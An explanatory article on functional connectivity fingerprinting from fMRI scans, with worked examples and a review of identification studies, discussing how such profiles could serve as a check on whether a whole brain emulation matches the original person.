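# Functional connectivity fingerprinting as a check on whether a brain emulation matches the original person

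## Brain scans, connectivity profiles and the idea of checking an emulation from the inside

Functional connectivity fingerprinting identifies a person from a brain scan. A scanner records activity in many parts of the brain for several minutes, and researchers then compute which parts rise and fall in activity together. The resulting pattern differs enough between people, and changes little enough within one person, that researchers can usually pick someone's second scan out of a large set by comparing it with the first. Neuroscientists developed the method to study differences between living people, but it might also help to check a whole brain emulation, which is a computer model meant to reproduce the internal causal workings of one particular brain. If someone built an emulation, earlier scans of the person would preserve some evidence of how the original brain worked, and comparing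 them with the emulation's internal activity might show changes that conversation and psychological tests miss.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any claim about how well connectivity profiles would work for comparing an emulation with the original person is an inference from scans of living people and from simulations far cruder than an emulation would have to be.

### What the scanner records

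Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly. Active neurons consume energy, and within a few seconds nearby blood vessels bring in more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties, so the scanner picks up a slightly stronger signal where activity has risen, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it and blurs brief events together.

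The scanner divides the brain into small cubes a few millimetres across and takes a reading from each one every second or two. To compare people, researchers usually group the cubes using a parcellation, a division of the brain into a fixed set of regions, and average the signal within each region. They have to use the same parcellation for every person and every scan so that region 17, for example, always refers to the same part of the brain.

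Many of these are resting-state recordings, in which the participant lies awake and still, often looking at a cross on a screen, for anything from five minutes to half an hour or more. Each region's signal still drifts up and down during rest, and regions that work together tend to drift together. Resting takes no skill, so the recording is easy to repeat years later, but the experimenter cannot control what the participant thinks about.

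### From a recording to a connectivity profile

Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the activity of two brain regions over time. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two regions with signals x and y, recorded at the same moments and with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

with the sums running over all the moments in the recording. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the two signals rise and fall in step, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A high value does not mean that nerve fibres run directly between the two regions, since a third region may be driving both.

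Suppose a parcellation had only four regions, A, B, C and D. They form six pairs: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. Each pair, together with the strength of its functional connectivity, is an edge. One person's recording might give the edges, in that order, the (invented) values

(0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4).

This list is the person's connectivity profile, known in the literature as a "fingerprint". A set of n regions gives n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the 268-region parcellation used in much of the fingerprinting work yields 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 numbers per recording. The profile summarizes which regions' signals tended to vary together, but it does not preserve how the signals changed from moment to moment.

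### What would make a model an emulation

A model can reproduce what a system does without reproducing how the system does it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that still supplies the field's vocabulary, reserved the word simulation for a model that mimics outward results and the word emulation for one that mimics the internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. They also gave a stricter version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I and yields outputs O by a rule g:

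x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if its outputs match the first's within a tolerance when both get the same inputs and start from nearly the same state. It emulates the first only if F is the same as the first system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

The strict version is too demanding for brains. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two histories diverge. They therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation follows a course the original might have taken. An emulation that met this standard would still not reproduce the original's scan signal second by second, and neither would the living person on another day. A check based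 on scans has to compare some summary that stays similar despite this divergence, and a connectivity profile is a reasonable candidate.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept the 2008 distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would either draw on the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

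Sandberg and Bostrom also listed what success could mean, in a series of levels.

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution, three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that each component in the scan has its entry |
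| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity of the kind the species shows, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have produced |
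| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original mind |

Scans become relevant at Level 5, which requires that the emulation's activity be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". Fingerprinting studies apply the same rule to living people by matching a scan to the most similar one in a set. If the invented profile above is person P's first scan, a second scan of P might give (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4), and a scan of another person, Q, might give (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1). The correlation between the lists is 0.95 for P's two scans and 0.42 for P's first scan and Q's, so the rule matches P's two scans.

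One weakness of the rule is that it is relative. An emulation whose profile correlated with P's at 0.50 and with Q's at 0.42 would satisfy it, even though P's own second scan matched P's profile far more closely. "Any other brain" also covers billions of people, far more than any collection of scans includes. Besides resemblance, Sandberg and Bostrom expect an individual emulation at level 5 to keep most of the original's memories and skills.

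Sandberg and Bostrom set levels 6a to 6c aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and thought it unclear how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. Level 6a is social and behavioural. At its limit, the emulation would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original could not tell which of the two was answering. Level 6b concerns consciousness, and level 6c concerns whether the original person would have reason to care about the emulation's future as their own. A connectivity profile bears directly on level 5 but not on any of these three.

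### How far emulation has come

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses joining them. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, complete connectomes existed only for small organisms such as the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped volume was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In humans, it was a similar volume of temporal cortex in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording lagged behind mapping, as no team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm.

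In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the largest so far by number of neurons. They still regard a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons as out of reach. They also mention a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Among the animal studies, this dataset comes closest to what a check on an emulation would need, which is a functional record of an individual to compare with a reconstruction of that individual.

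A wiring diagram is not yet a working model because it gives the number of synapses between neurons but not how strong each one is, how long its signal takes or what electrical properties the neurons have (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The best-known simulation of the whole fly brain, from 2024, therefore gives every neuron the same parameters and scales the strength of all connections by a single constant, found by trial and error. Artificially stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons still activates its feeding circuit. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) and *The cyborg fly* (2026), subtitled "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins", examine how much behaviour wiring can produce without training.

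In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team joined the 2024 brain model, with some 140,000 neurons, to an existing simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, groomed itself and fed. A few neurons leading out of the brain set its speed and direction, but the leg movements came from separate controllers that had learned to imitate walking flies. The system largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, and its long-term goal is to emulate a human brain.

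### Why behaviour is not enough

The emulated fly looked right, and the dispute that followed Eon's announcement was over what that proved. A human emulation would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

Behavioural tests generally reveal less than one would like about whether an emulation matches the original person. Any test covers a finite number of questions and situations, and many possible systems could respond acceptably to all of them yet differ elsewhere. An examiner sees only the outputs for the inputs that came up, not the rule that produced them. Relatives could question an emulation for months without touching on a missing memory, or on a commitment that would show only under some rare pressure. The concern is with differences that would affect behaviour later, in circumstances nobody thought to test, rather than differences that would never affect it.

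In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of the *C. elegans* worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body's 148 sensors reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and an added artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this added network, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward), until the legs copied the recorded movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Because all the learning took place in the added network, Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's. eLife's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses and a fuller description of the methods.

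The experiment shows that realistic behavior can come from entirely the wrong brain, although walking is a narrow skill and a wrong brain would presumably be much harder to hide in years of conversation. The experiment also supplied an obvious control for Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached to the same body in this way might walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in the same article that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

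Some critics wanted evidence from inside the model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply to Eon's video, asks whether the simulated brain showed known signatures of fly neurophysiology, such as the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons and serves the insect as a compass. No one can record a human brain neuron by neuron in this way. fMRI covers the whole brain of a healthy living person without surgery, but in far less detail. When the brain is divided into 268 regions, each region averages over more than 300 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think fMRI is too coarse to build an emulation from, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that participants in their 2007 workshop expected that capturing what is specific to one brain would require at least a model of individual firing neurons. fMRI could still serve as a check, because a measurement too coarse to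 guide construction can reveal that something has gone wrong, but it will miss any error that leaves the large-scale pattern intact.

Internal measurements are also finite, and a model can imitate them as it can imitate behaviour. The worm neurons in the digital sphinx showed regular rhythms while the fly walked, but only because its moving legs fed rhythmic signals back to them. In December 2026 IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* described a "digital twin" of a mouse, which an AI agent at the start-up Exin had fitted over three nights to one animal's electrical brain signals, muscle signals and movements. Exin's claims have not been peer reviewed. Even if they hold up, a model fitted to predict brain signals is a simulation in the 2008 sense, and its agreement with those signals shows mainly that the fitting worked. An internal check is therefore most informative when it uses held-out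 data, meaning recordings that the builder of the emulation never had.

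## How a person is matched to an earlier scan

Researchers scan everyone in a group twice, usually on different days, and turn each scan into a connectivity profile. They correlate every profile from the first session with every profile from the second, then match each second scan to the person whose first scan is most similar. The identification accuracy is the percentage of second scans matched to the correct person.

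Preti, Van De Ville and Amico (2025) put the procedure into two formulas. If c(i, 1) is person i's profile from the first session and c(j, 2) is person j's profile from the second, then

I[i, j] = sim(c(i, 1), c(j, 2)),

predict(j) = the i that makes I[i, j] largest.

The table of similarities, I, is called the identifiability matrix. Most studies use the Pearson correlation for the similarity, sim, so they use correlation twice, first to obtain each edge and then to compare two whole lists of edges.

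### A worked example with three people

Suppose P, Q and R were each scanned twice, and a four-region parcellation gave six edges, as in the earlier example. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4) |
| Q | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1) |
| R | (0.1, 0.5, 0.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.2) |

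The comparison of R's second scan with P's first starts by subtracting each list's average, which is 0.2 for both. That leaves (0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.0) for R and (0.4, −0.1, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2) for P. The products of matching entries add up to 0.25. The squares add up to 0.22 for R and 0.42 for P, so the correlation is 0.25 / √(0.22 × 0.42) = 0.82. The same arithmetic for the other eight pairs fills in the matrix.

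| | P's first scan | Q's first scan | R's first scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's second scan | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Q's second scan | 0.42 | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| R's second scan | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

Reading along the rows matches P and Q correctly. R's second scan correlates at 0.62 with R's own first scan but at 0.82 with P's, so the procedure attributes it to P, and the accuracy is two out of three. Reading down the columns starts from a first scan and looks for its second, which matches all three people correctly. Researchers therefore often run the comparison both ways. In a group of 20 people with schizophrenia, Larabi, Gell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints*, got 95 per cent accuracy in one direction and 100 per cent in the other.

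Accuracy measures how often a person's scan is most similar to their own earlier scan, but not by how much. Preti and colleagues describe a second score, differential identifiability, which is the average similarity between scans of the same person minus the average similarity between scans of different people. In the example it is 0.84 − 0.27 = 0.57. A group could have high accuracy but low differential identifiability if each person's two scans hardly resembled each other and scans of different people resembled each other slightly less.

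The procedure also always returns a match, even when the person has no earlier scan. If P had not been scanned in the first session, the procedure would still match P's second scan to someone (here R, at 0.24). To test an emulation, the procedure would use the emulation's profile in place of the second scan and compare it with earlier scans of the original person and many others. Because the rule is relative, like Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5, a match to the right person would be a minimum requirement. How much more it would show depends on how hard the identification was to get right.

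### The first identification studies

Biazoli, Salum and colleagues (2017), in *Functional connectome fingerprint*, credit the original procedure to Miranda-Dominguez and colleagues, who introduced it in 2014 as "connectotyping". Unlike the method above, connectotyping models each brain region's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of the others and uses the fitted weights as the person's signature. A person's model could predict that person's signals in a later recording. Miranda-Dominguez and colleagues found such signatures in both humans and monkeys.

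A year later, Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) made the approach widely known. They applied the 268-region parcellation to scans of 126 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American effort to map the brain's wiring. According to Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*, they picked the correct person 93 to 94 per cent of the time when both scans were taken at rest. Guessing would have succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

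Accuracy fell to between 54 and 87 per cent when the two scans were taken during different activities, either rest and a task or two different tasks. Even 54 per cent is far above chance, which supports Finn's view that a brain remains recognisable when it does something different. But it also means that 58 of the 126 people were matched to somebody else. Changing the activity alters the profile enough to hide much of what is individual about it. This suggests that a person and their emulation should be doing the same thing during the recordings, because otherwise a mismatch may reflect only the difference in activity.

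Finn and colleagues then repeated the matching with edges from one brain network at a time. The frontoparietal network, which is involved in attention control and other demanding mental work, gave more accurate matches than the whole brain, with accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent at rest and 80 to 90 per cent for most other comparisons. Separately, it was also the network most strongly linked to the participants' reasoning scores.

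Later studies tested the method over longer intervals and a wider range of ages. Horien, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *The individual functional connectome is unique and stable over months to years*, found that individual differences lasted over intervals from three months to one or two years and were still detectable at above-chance levels across three years. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* covers 483 people aged 18 to 89, who were identifiable at every age. The correlation between a person's own scans fell from early adulthood into middle age and then rose again.

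The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal when participants are performing tasks. Treating a connectivity profile as a plain list ignores how the values in the original matrix constrain one another, and some researchers use distances that account for this. In *Alpha-Z divergence unveils further distinct phenotypic traits of human brain connectivity fingerprint* (Uddin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one such distance identified people almost perfectly at rest and about 80 per cent of the time in a task involving emotion. Three other distances of the same general type reached only about 30 per cent in that task. This is partly because the correlation matrix is rank-deficient when a parcellation has more regions than the recording has time points, which makes some distances fail. Anyone testing an emulation would have to choose the measure beforehand, since choosing it afterwards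 could turn a failure into a success.

### How few edges are enough

*High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) tested whether identification needs most of the edges in a profile, using 3,333 scans of 835 people from the Human Connectome Project. Its main parcellation had 360 regions and so 64,620 edges.

They split the participants into two halves. In one half, they scored each edge by dividing its variation between people by its variation between scans of the same person, so a score above 1 meant the edge differed more between people than within them. They then identified people in the other half using only the highest-scoring edges. As few as 40 edges, about 0.06 per cent of the total, gave near-perfect accuracy. Because they chose the edges using different people from those they tested, the result cannot come from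 selecting edges that happened to work for the test group.

None of those 40 edges was indispensable. In the finest parcellations, identification stayed near-perfect without the top-scoring 15 per cent of all edges. Random sets of 323 edges gave over 98 per cent accuracy on average. Byrge and Kennedy also removed whole networks in turn, including the frontoparietal network, and accuracy stayed high each time. This is because 99.98 per cent of edges scored above 1. Individual differences are strongest in frontoparietal regions, but nearly every edge differs a little between people, and a few hundred edges together are enough to identify someone.

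This makes identification easy, but it also makes it a coarse check on an emulation. Suppose an emulation reproduced most of the original's large-scale connectivity but got the frontoparietal network badly wrong. Byrge and Kennedy's results with that network left out suggest that the other edges could still identify the right person, provided the faulty ones did not outweigh them. Nobody has tried this with an emulation, but the inference is fairly direct. Running the identification separately for each network would partly fix the problem, since several networks are enough on their own to identify a person. If one network no longer matched the original while the others did, that network would be the place to look for the fault.

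Ranking the edges in advance may be harder for some people than for others. Byrge and Kennedy found that the ranking was almost the same in both halves of their participants (the scores correlated at 0.97). In *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan*, however, the edges that made a person resemble their own earlier scan differed between individuals. A shortlist of edges based on young volunteers might therefore work poorly for an emulation of an 80-year-old.

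Identification also needs little data. With at least seven minutes of each scan, Byrge and Kennedy needed fewer than 60 edges for very high accuracy, and with three minutes they needed fewer than 194. Other researchers have found that a stable estimate of one person's connectivity requires hours of scanning. Both findings can be true because a rough profile can still be much closer to its owner's other scans than to anyone else's. But a scan good enough for identification may be too imprecise to reveal a small change in the same person.

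### Local measures, and a test that allows "no match"

Edges describe relations between regions, which may be far apart. Larabi and colleagues asked whether activity within each region could identify people equally well. They used data from 399 unrelated participants in the Human Connectome Project, each scanned twice at rest and seven times during tasks within two days, and placed 264 small spheres across the brain. Their best local measure, regional homogeneity, is how closely the signals of neighbouring points inside a sphere rise and fall together. Two others measure how strongly the signal fluctuates at low frequencies, one of them relative to fluctuations at all frequencies.

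Every measure, including connectivity, reached 100 per cent accuracy between the two resting scans. The measures differed only when at least one scan was a task scan.

| Measure | Rest against rest | Other pairings, average |
|---|---|---|
| Regional homogeneity | 100% | 100% |
| Strength of slow fluctuations | 100% | 96% |
| Relative strength of slow fluctuations | 100% | 92% |
| Connectivity profile | 100% | 84% |
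| Connectivity profile, compressed to 264 numbers | 100% | 99% |

A connectivity profile over 264 regions has 34,716 entries, while each local measure has 264. Compressing the profile to 264 entries removed most of its disadvantage, as the last row shows, so Larabi and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to a difference between the signals. The perfect score also depends in part on how the brain is divided into regions. With two other parcellations, accuracy outside the rest-against-rest comparison dropped to 51 per cent for connectivity and to between 62 and 67 per cent for regional homogeneity.

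Larabi and colleagues also tested matching without assuming that a match exists. They trained a classifier on the resting scans of 70 per cent of the participants to decide whether two scans came from the same person, then tested it on the remaining participants. Using only the correlation between two connectivity profiles, the classifier accepted almost no pairs, correct or false. When it used the differences on individual edges, it accepted many correct matches but also many false ones. The local measures did clearly better. One likely reason the classifier accepted so few pairs from the correlation alone is that it was trained on pairs of resting scans, which resemble each other more than a resting scan resembles a task scan, so its threshold was too high.

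Checking an emulation would involve this harder form of the question, whether a profile belongs to a particular individual at all. That is verification, and it needs a threshold and known error rates, which identification accuracy does not provide. The check should also include local measures alongside connectivity, because an emulation might reproduce the relations between regions but get the activity inside them wrong.

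### Why the number of people matters

An accuracy figure means little without the number of people compared. A scan is matched correctly only if its owner's other scan beats the scans of all the strangers in the group. If each stranger has a probability p of beating the true match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of success among n people is

(1 − p)^(n − 1).

If the error rate per comparison, p, is 0.1 per cent, the chance of identifying the right person among 126 people is 0.999^125, or 88 per cent. Among 10,000 people, it is below 0.01 per cent. A method that looks excellent in a laboratory sample can thus be useless in a town, even though its error rate per comparison is the same.

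The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Errors may instead be concentrated in some people, for instance those who moved in the scanner or have unremarkable profiles, whose scans resemble many strangers' earlier scans more than their own. Suppose that 90 per cent of people were never mismatched and that, for the remaining 10 per cent, each stranger had a 1 per cent chance of being the closer match. The average error rate per comparison would still be 0.1 per cent, but accuracy would stay at or above 90 per cent however large the group grew, whereas with independent errors it would keep falling toward zero.

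| People compared | Errors spread evenly | Errors confined to 10% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 88% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 90% |

A result from 126 people is not enough to tell which column is more accurate. Larger tests help somewhat. Waller and colleagues (2017) examined how well the method generalises and concluded that people's profiles have much in common but still contain an important individual part. Byrge and Kennedy kept accuracies above 98 per cent with several hundred people in the test half, and they found the same pattern when they left out relatives, who might resemble one another. However, Preti and colleagues note that differential identifiability tends to fall as samples grow, because a larger group is more likely to contain people with similar profiles.

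A perfect score among several hundred people is far from showing that a person can be distinguished from "any other brain", the standard at level 5. Larabi and colleagues compared each of 399 people with 398 strangers across two resting scans, about 159,000 comparisons in one direction, and no stranger's scan was a closer match than the person's own. If the comparisons were independent, this result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of one in 53,000. At that rate, accuracy would be about 83 per cent among 10,000 people and practically zero among a million. These figures are worst cases, and they are only a rough guide because the same people recur in many of the comparisons.

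Estimates at much larger scales exist for a different kind of scan, structural brain images with the face removed. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jwa and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy was 9.6 per cent with 157 possible matches, 0.8 per cent with 6,500 and 0.03 per cent with 865,000. Accuracy fell far less steeply than the formula that assumes independence predicts, since an error rate that gives 9.6 per cent among 157 people would leave practically no successes among 6,500. We would expect this slower fall if some people were much easier to identify than others. It is not known whether connectivity profiles behave the same way at that scale.

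Anyone checking an emulation already knows who the original is supposed to be, so they would not need to search among all living people. The size of the comparison group still matters because it determines how impressive a correct identification is. Picking P from 126 volunteers rules out a profile that is merely typical of human beings. A harder test would include people who are difficult to tell apart from P, such as siblings and people of the same age scanned on the same machine.

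### Distinctive without being a name

Calling a connectivity profile a "fingerprint" suggests that a stranger could use it to find out whose it is. Pernet and colleagues, a group of 26 specialists, examined that possibility for 34 types of brain imaging data, rating each on a scale from 1 to 5. They distinguished re-identification from singling out. Re-identification means attaching a name to the data, for instance by matching a face reconstructed from a scan to a photograph. Singling out means telling one person's data from other people's, including across repeated scans.

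Connectivity matrices from BOLD recordings scored 4.0 for singling out but only 2.0 for re-identification, so the group classed them as "distinctive". The only type classed as identifiable was the unaltered structural scan, which can show the face and scored 5.0 and 4.0 on the same measures. The re-identification score for connectivity matrices is low because there are no widely available collections of named brain scans to match a profile against, not because the profiles are weak. Pernet and colleagues criticise their own field for writing "identification" where studies have demonstrated only uniqueness, since lawyers and data protection officers may take the word literally.

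An emulation project would have the named scans that an outsider lacks, so the relevant rating is the one for singling out. That rating adds little independent support because it is an expert judgement, only five people took part in the group discussion of connectivity data, and the evidence listed for BOLD connectivity is mostly the identification studies themselves, including those by Finn, Miranda-Dominguez, and Byrge and Kennedy.

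## Recording the baseline scans and separating brain activity from body and anatomy

Byrge and Kennedy identified people within a group from a few minutes of scanning, but a baseline for checking an emulation has to be more precise. It should record the person's typical connectivity profile and how much it varies from day to day, so that researchers can compare any later mismatch with that variation. They also have to finish recording early, because illness or age may alter the profile and nobody can scan the person again after death.

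The main choices are how long each session lasts, how many sessions to run, what the person does in the scanner, which scanner to use and how far apart to space the scans. All of them depend on how well the measurements repeat.

### Why unreliable edges make a recognisable profile

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement shows the same differences between people. The usual index is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is

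ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within)),

where V(between) is the variance of the stable differences between people and V(within) is the variance of one person's readings from session to session, including measurement noise. An edge with an ICC near 1 separates people consistently. At 0, a person's two scans differ from each other as much as two strangers' scans do. Researchers commonly call values below 0.4 poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

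Single edges score poorly on this index. *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity* (Noble, Scheinost and Constable, 2019) pooled the published studies and found that the average edge had poor reliability. *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days* (Tozzi, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) examined 833 healthy people scanned on two consecutive days, and only a small share of edges reached good or excellent values. In *The YOUth cohort study*, a test of a scanning protocol on adults, the mean ICC was 0.36, and individual edges ranged from −0.41 to 0.85. Estimates can fall below zero when a person's own scans differ more than strangers' scans do. The pattern averaged over the whole group, however, was almost the same in both sessions, with a correlation of 0.95.

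Edges this unreliable can still identify a person when many are combined. Suppose every edge had an ICC of 0.36 and we subtracted the group average from each. The remaining deviations would correlate at about 0.36 between two scans of the same person and at about 0 between scans of unrelated people. The correlation between unrelated people would vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of independent edges. That is 0.1 for 100 independent edges and 0.03 for 1,000, so the person's own scan would match clearly better than nearly every stranger's. Real edges are not independent, since many share a region, but a profile has tens of thousands of them.

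At an ICC of 0.36, only 36 per cent of the variance in a single edge comes from the person, and the rest comes from the session. If one edge in an emulation differed from one earlier scan, nobody could tell whether the emulation was wrong or the scan was noisy.

Averaging over k sessions helps, by an amount that the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

ICC(k) = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC).

| Sessions averaged | Reliability of an edge that starts at 0.36 |
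|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.93 |

The formula assumes that errors in different sessions are unrelated. If the person fidgets the same way in every session, averaging the sessions will preserve the effect of the fidgeting along with the person's connectivity.

### Minutes and sessions

Resting scans have usually lasted five to ten minutes, but Elliott (2019) argues that reliably detecting differences between individuals takes more than 25. Five to ten minutes is often enough to identify a person. *Heritability of the human connectome* reports that connectotyping, a method that predicts each region's activity from the others, needs only two and a half minutes.

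Shorter recordings still reduce accuracy when the group is large and the method uses every edge. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Functional fingerprinting for the developing brain using deep metric learning*, compared two runs from the same session for each of 893 adults. Ordinary connectivity profiles identified 81.6 per cent of them from runs of about 14 minutes and 63.2 per cent from runs cut to about four and a half minutes. Byrge and Kennedy got better results with three-minute recordings, probably in part because they had first selected the most distinctive edges.

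A few projects have scanned individuals for far longer. In the MyConnectome project, the psychologist Russell Poldrack had his own brain scanned repeatedly over about a year and a half. The Midnight Scan Club collected five hours of resting data and six hours of task data from each of ten adults, and Gordon (2017) used these to map each person's connectivity in detail.

For the same total scan time, several sessions on different days are better than one long session. Five hours in a single night would give a very precise picture of that night, including the effects of the person's tiredness and head position, but would not show how much the profile varies between days. Researchers need to know that variation to judge an emulation.

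### How much a profile changes with the day and the task

Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, used the Midnight Scan Club data to compare several sources of variation in the same people. They excluded one of the ten participants for moving too much. On each of ten days, the other nine had been scanned at rest and during four tasks, which involved dot patterns, words, remembered items and simple movements. The researchers pooled the ten days into two halves of five, computed profiles over 333 regions, and correlated every profile with every other. They then applied Fisher's z to the correlations, a standard transformation that stretches values near 1 so that differences can be added up. The last column below shows their averages converted back into ordinary correlations.

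| What two profiles had in common | Average similarity (z) | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person nor task | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Task only | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Person only | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Person and half of the sessions | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Person and task | 1.34 | 0.87 |

Two strangers doing different things have fairly similar connectivity profiles, because human brains share a basic layout. When both profiles come from the same person, similarity rises by about as much again (0.52). Doing the same task adds almost no similarity between strangers (0.04), but within one person it adds 0.26, half the effect of identity. A task therefore changes each person's profile in a way largely specific to that person, even when the task is as simple as moving a hand.

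The difference between days was small, at 0.05. Gratton and colleagues obtained similar results when they analysed the ten days separately. When they modelled each edge individually, the person's identity accounted for 50 per cent of the variance on average. The task accounted for 5 per cent, the person's particular response to the task for 9 per cent, and the session, alone or in combination with the person, for 2 to 3 per cent.

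An ordinary baseline would probably be less stable than these proportions suggest. The nine healthy adults in the sample were all scanned between midnight and 2 a.m., which kept the time of day from adding variation, and each estimate drew on an unusual amount of data. With shorter recordings at irregular hours, sessions would differ more. Drowsiness may explain part of the difference that remained between sessions, which was largest in regions that alertness is known to affect. Everyday moods seem to matter little. In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect*, people's daily emotional state accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in connectivity, and sometimes for none. Food and coffee may matter more, since Poldrack's connectivity differed between mornings when he had had both and mornings when he had had neither.

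The task result is the most useful for an emulation because it shows how large an error mismatched activities could cause. Even a flawless emulation, recorded during a memory task and compared with resting scans, should reach only about 0.79, and an examiner who expected 0.87 would wrongly report a fault. Matching the activities also allows a more demanding test of whether the emulation's profile shifts from rest to each task as the original person's did, since an emulation could have the right profile at rest and still respond to a task like somebody else. When Gratton and colleagues subtracted each person's resting profile from their task profiles, similarity fell by 86 per cent between people and by 73 per cent within a person. The remaining profiles still showed individual differences, and the similarity specific to a person and task hardly changed.

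Most existing studies have recorded people at rest, so there are plenty of resting scans for comparison. But it is unclear what the equivalent of lying still and looking at a cross would be for an emulation. A task at least defines what the person and the emulation should see and do. A baseline should therefore include both resting and task scans.

### The scanner

The obvious policy is to use the same scanner and settings throughout. Some settings also distort the image in ways that extra scans can offset. A scanner builds up each slice along one axis, the phase-encoding direction, and the image is stretched or squeezed along it, mostly near air-filled spaces such as the sinuses. Scanning the same brain with the opposite phase-encoding direction reverses the distortion.

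Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unique local gradient-based functional fingerprints enable precisely identifying individual infants over ages*, analysed resting scans of 103 infants recorded in both directions. They compared each child's first and last visits, on average 298 days apart, using ordinary profiles over 864 regions. They identified about 45 per cent of the infants using either direction alone and 61 per cent when they averaged the two. Some of this gain must come from having twice as much data rather than from cancelling the distortion. Either way, splitting each resting scan into two runs with opposite directions takes almost no extra effort.

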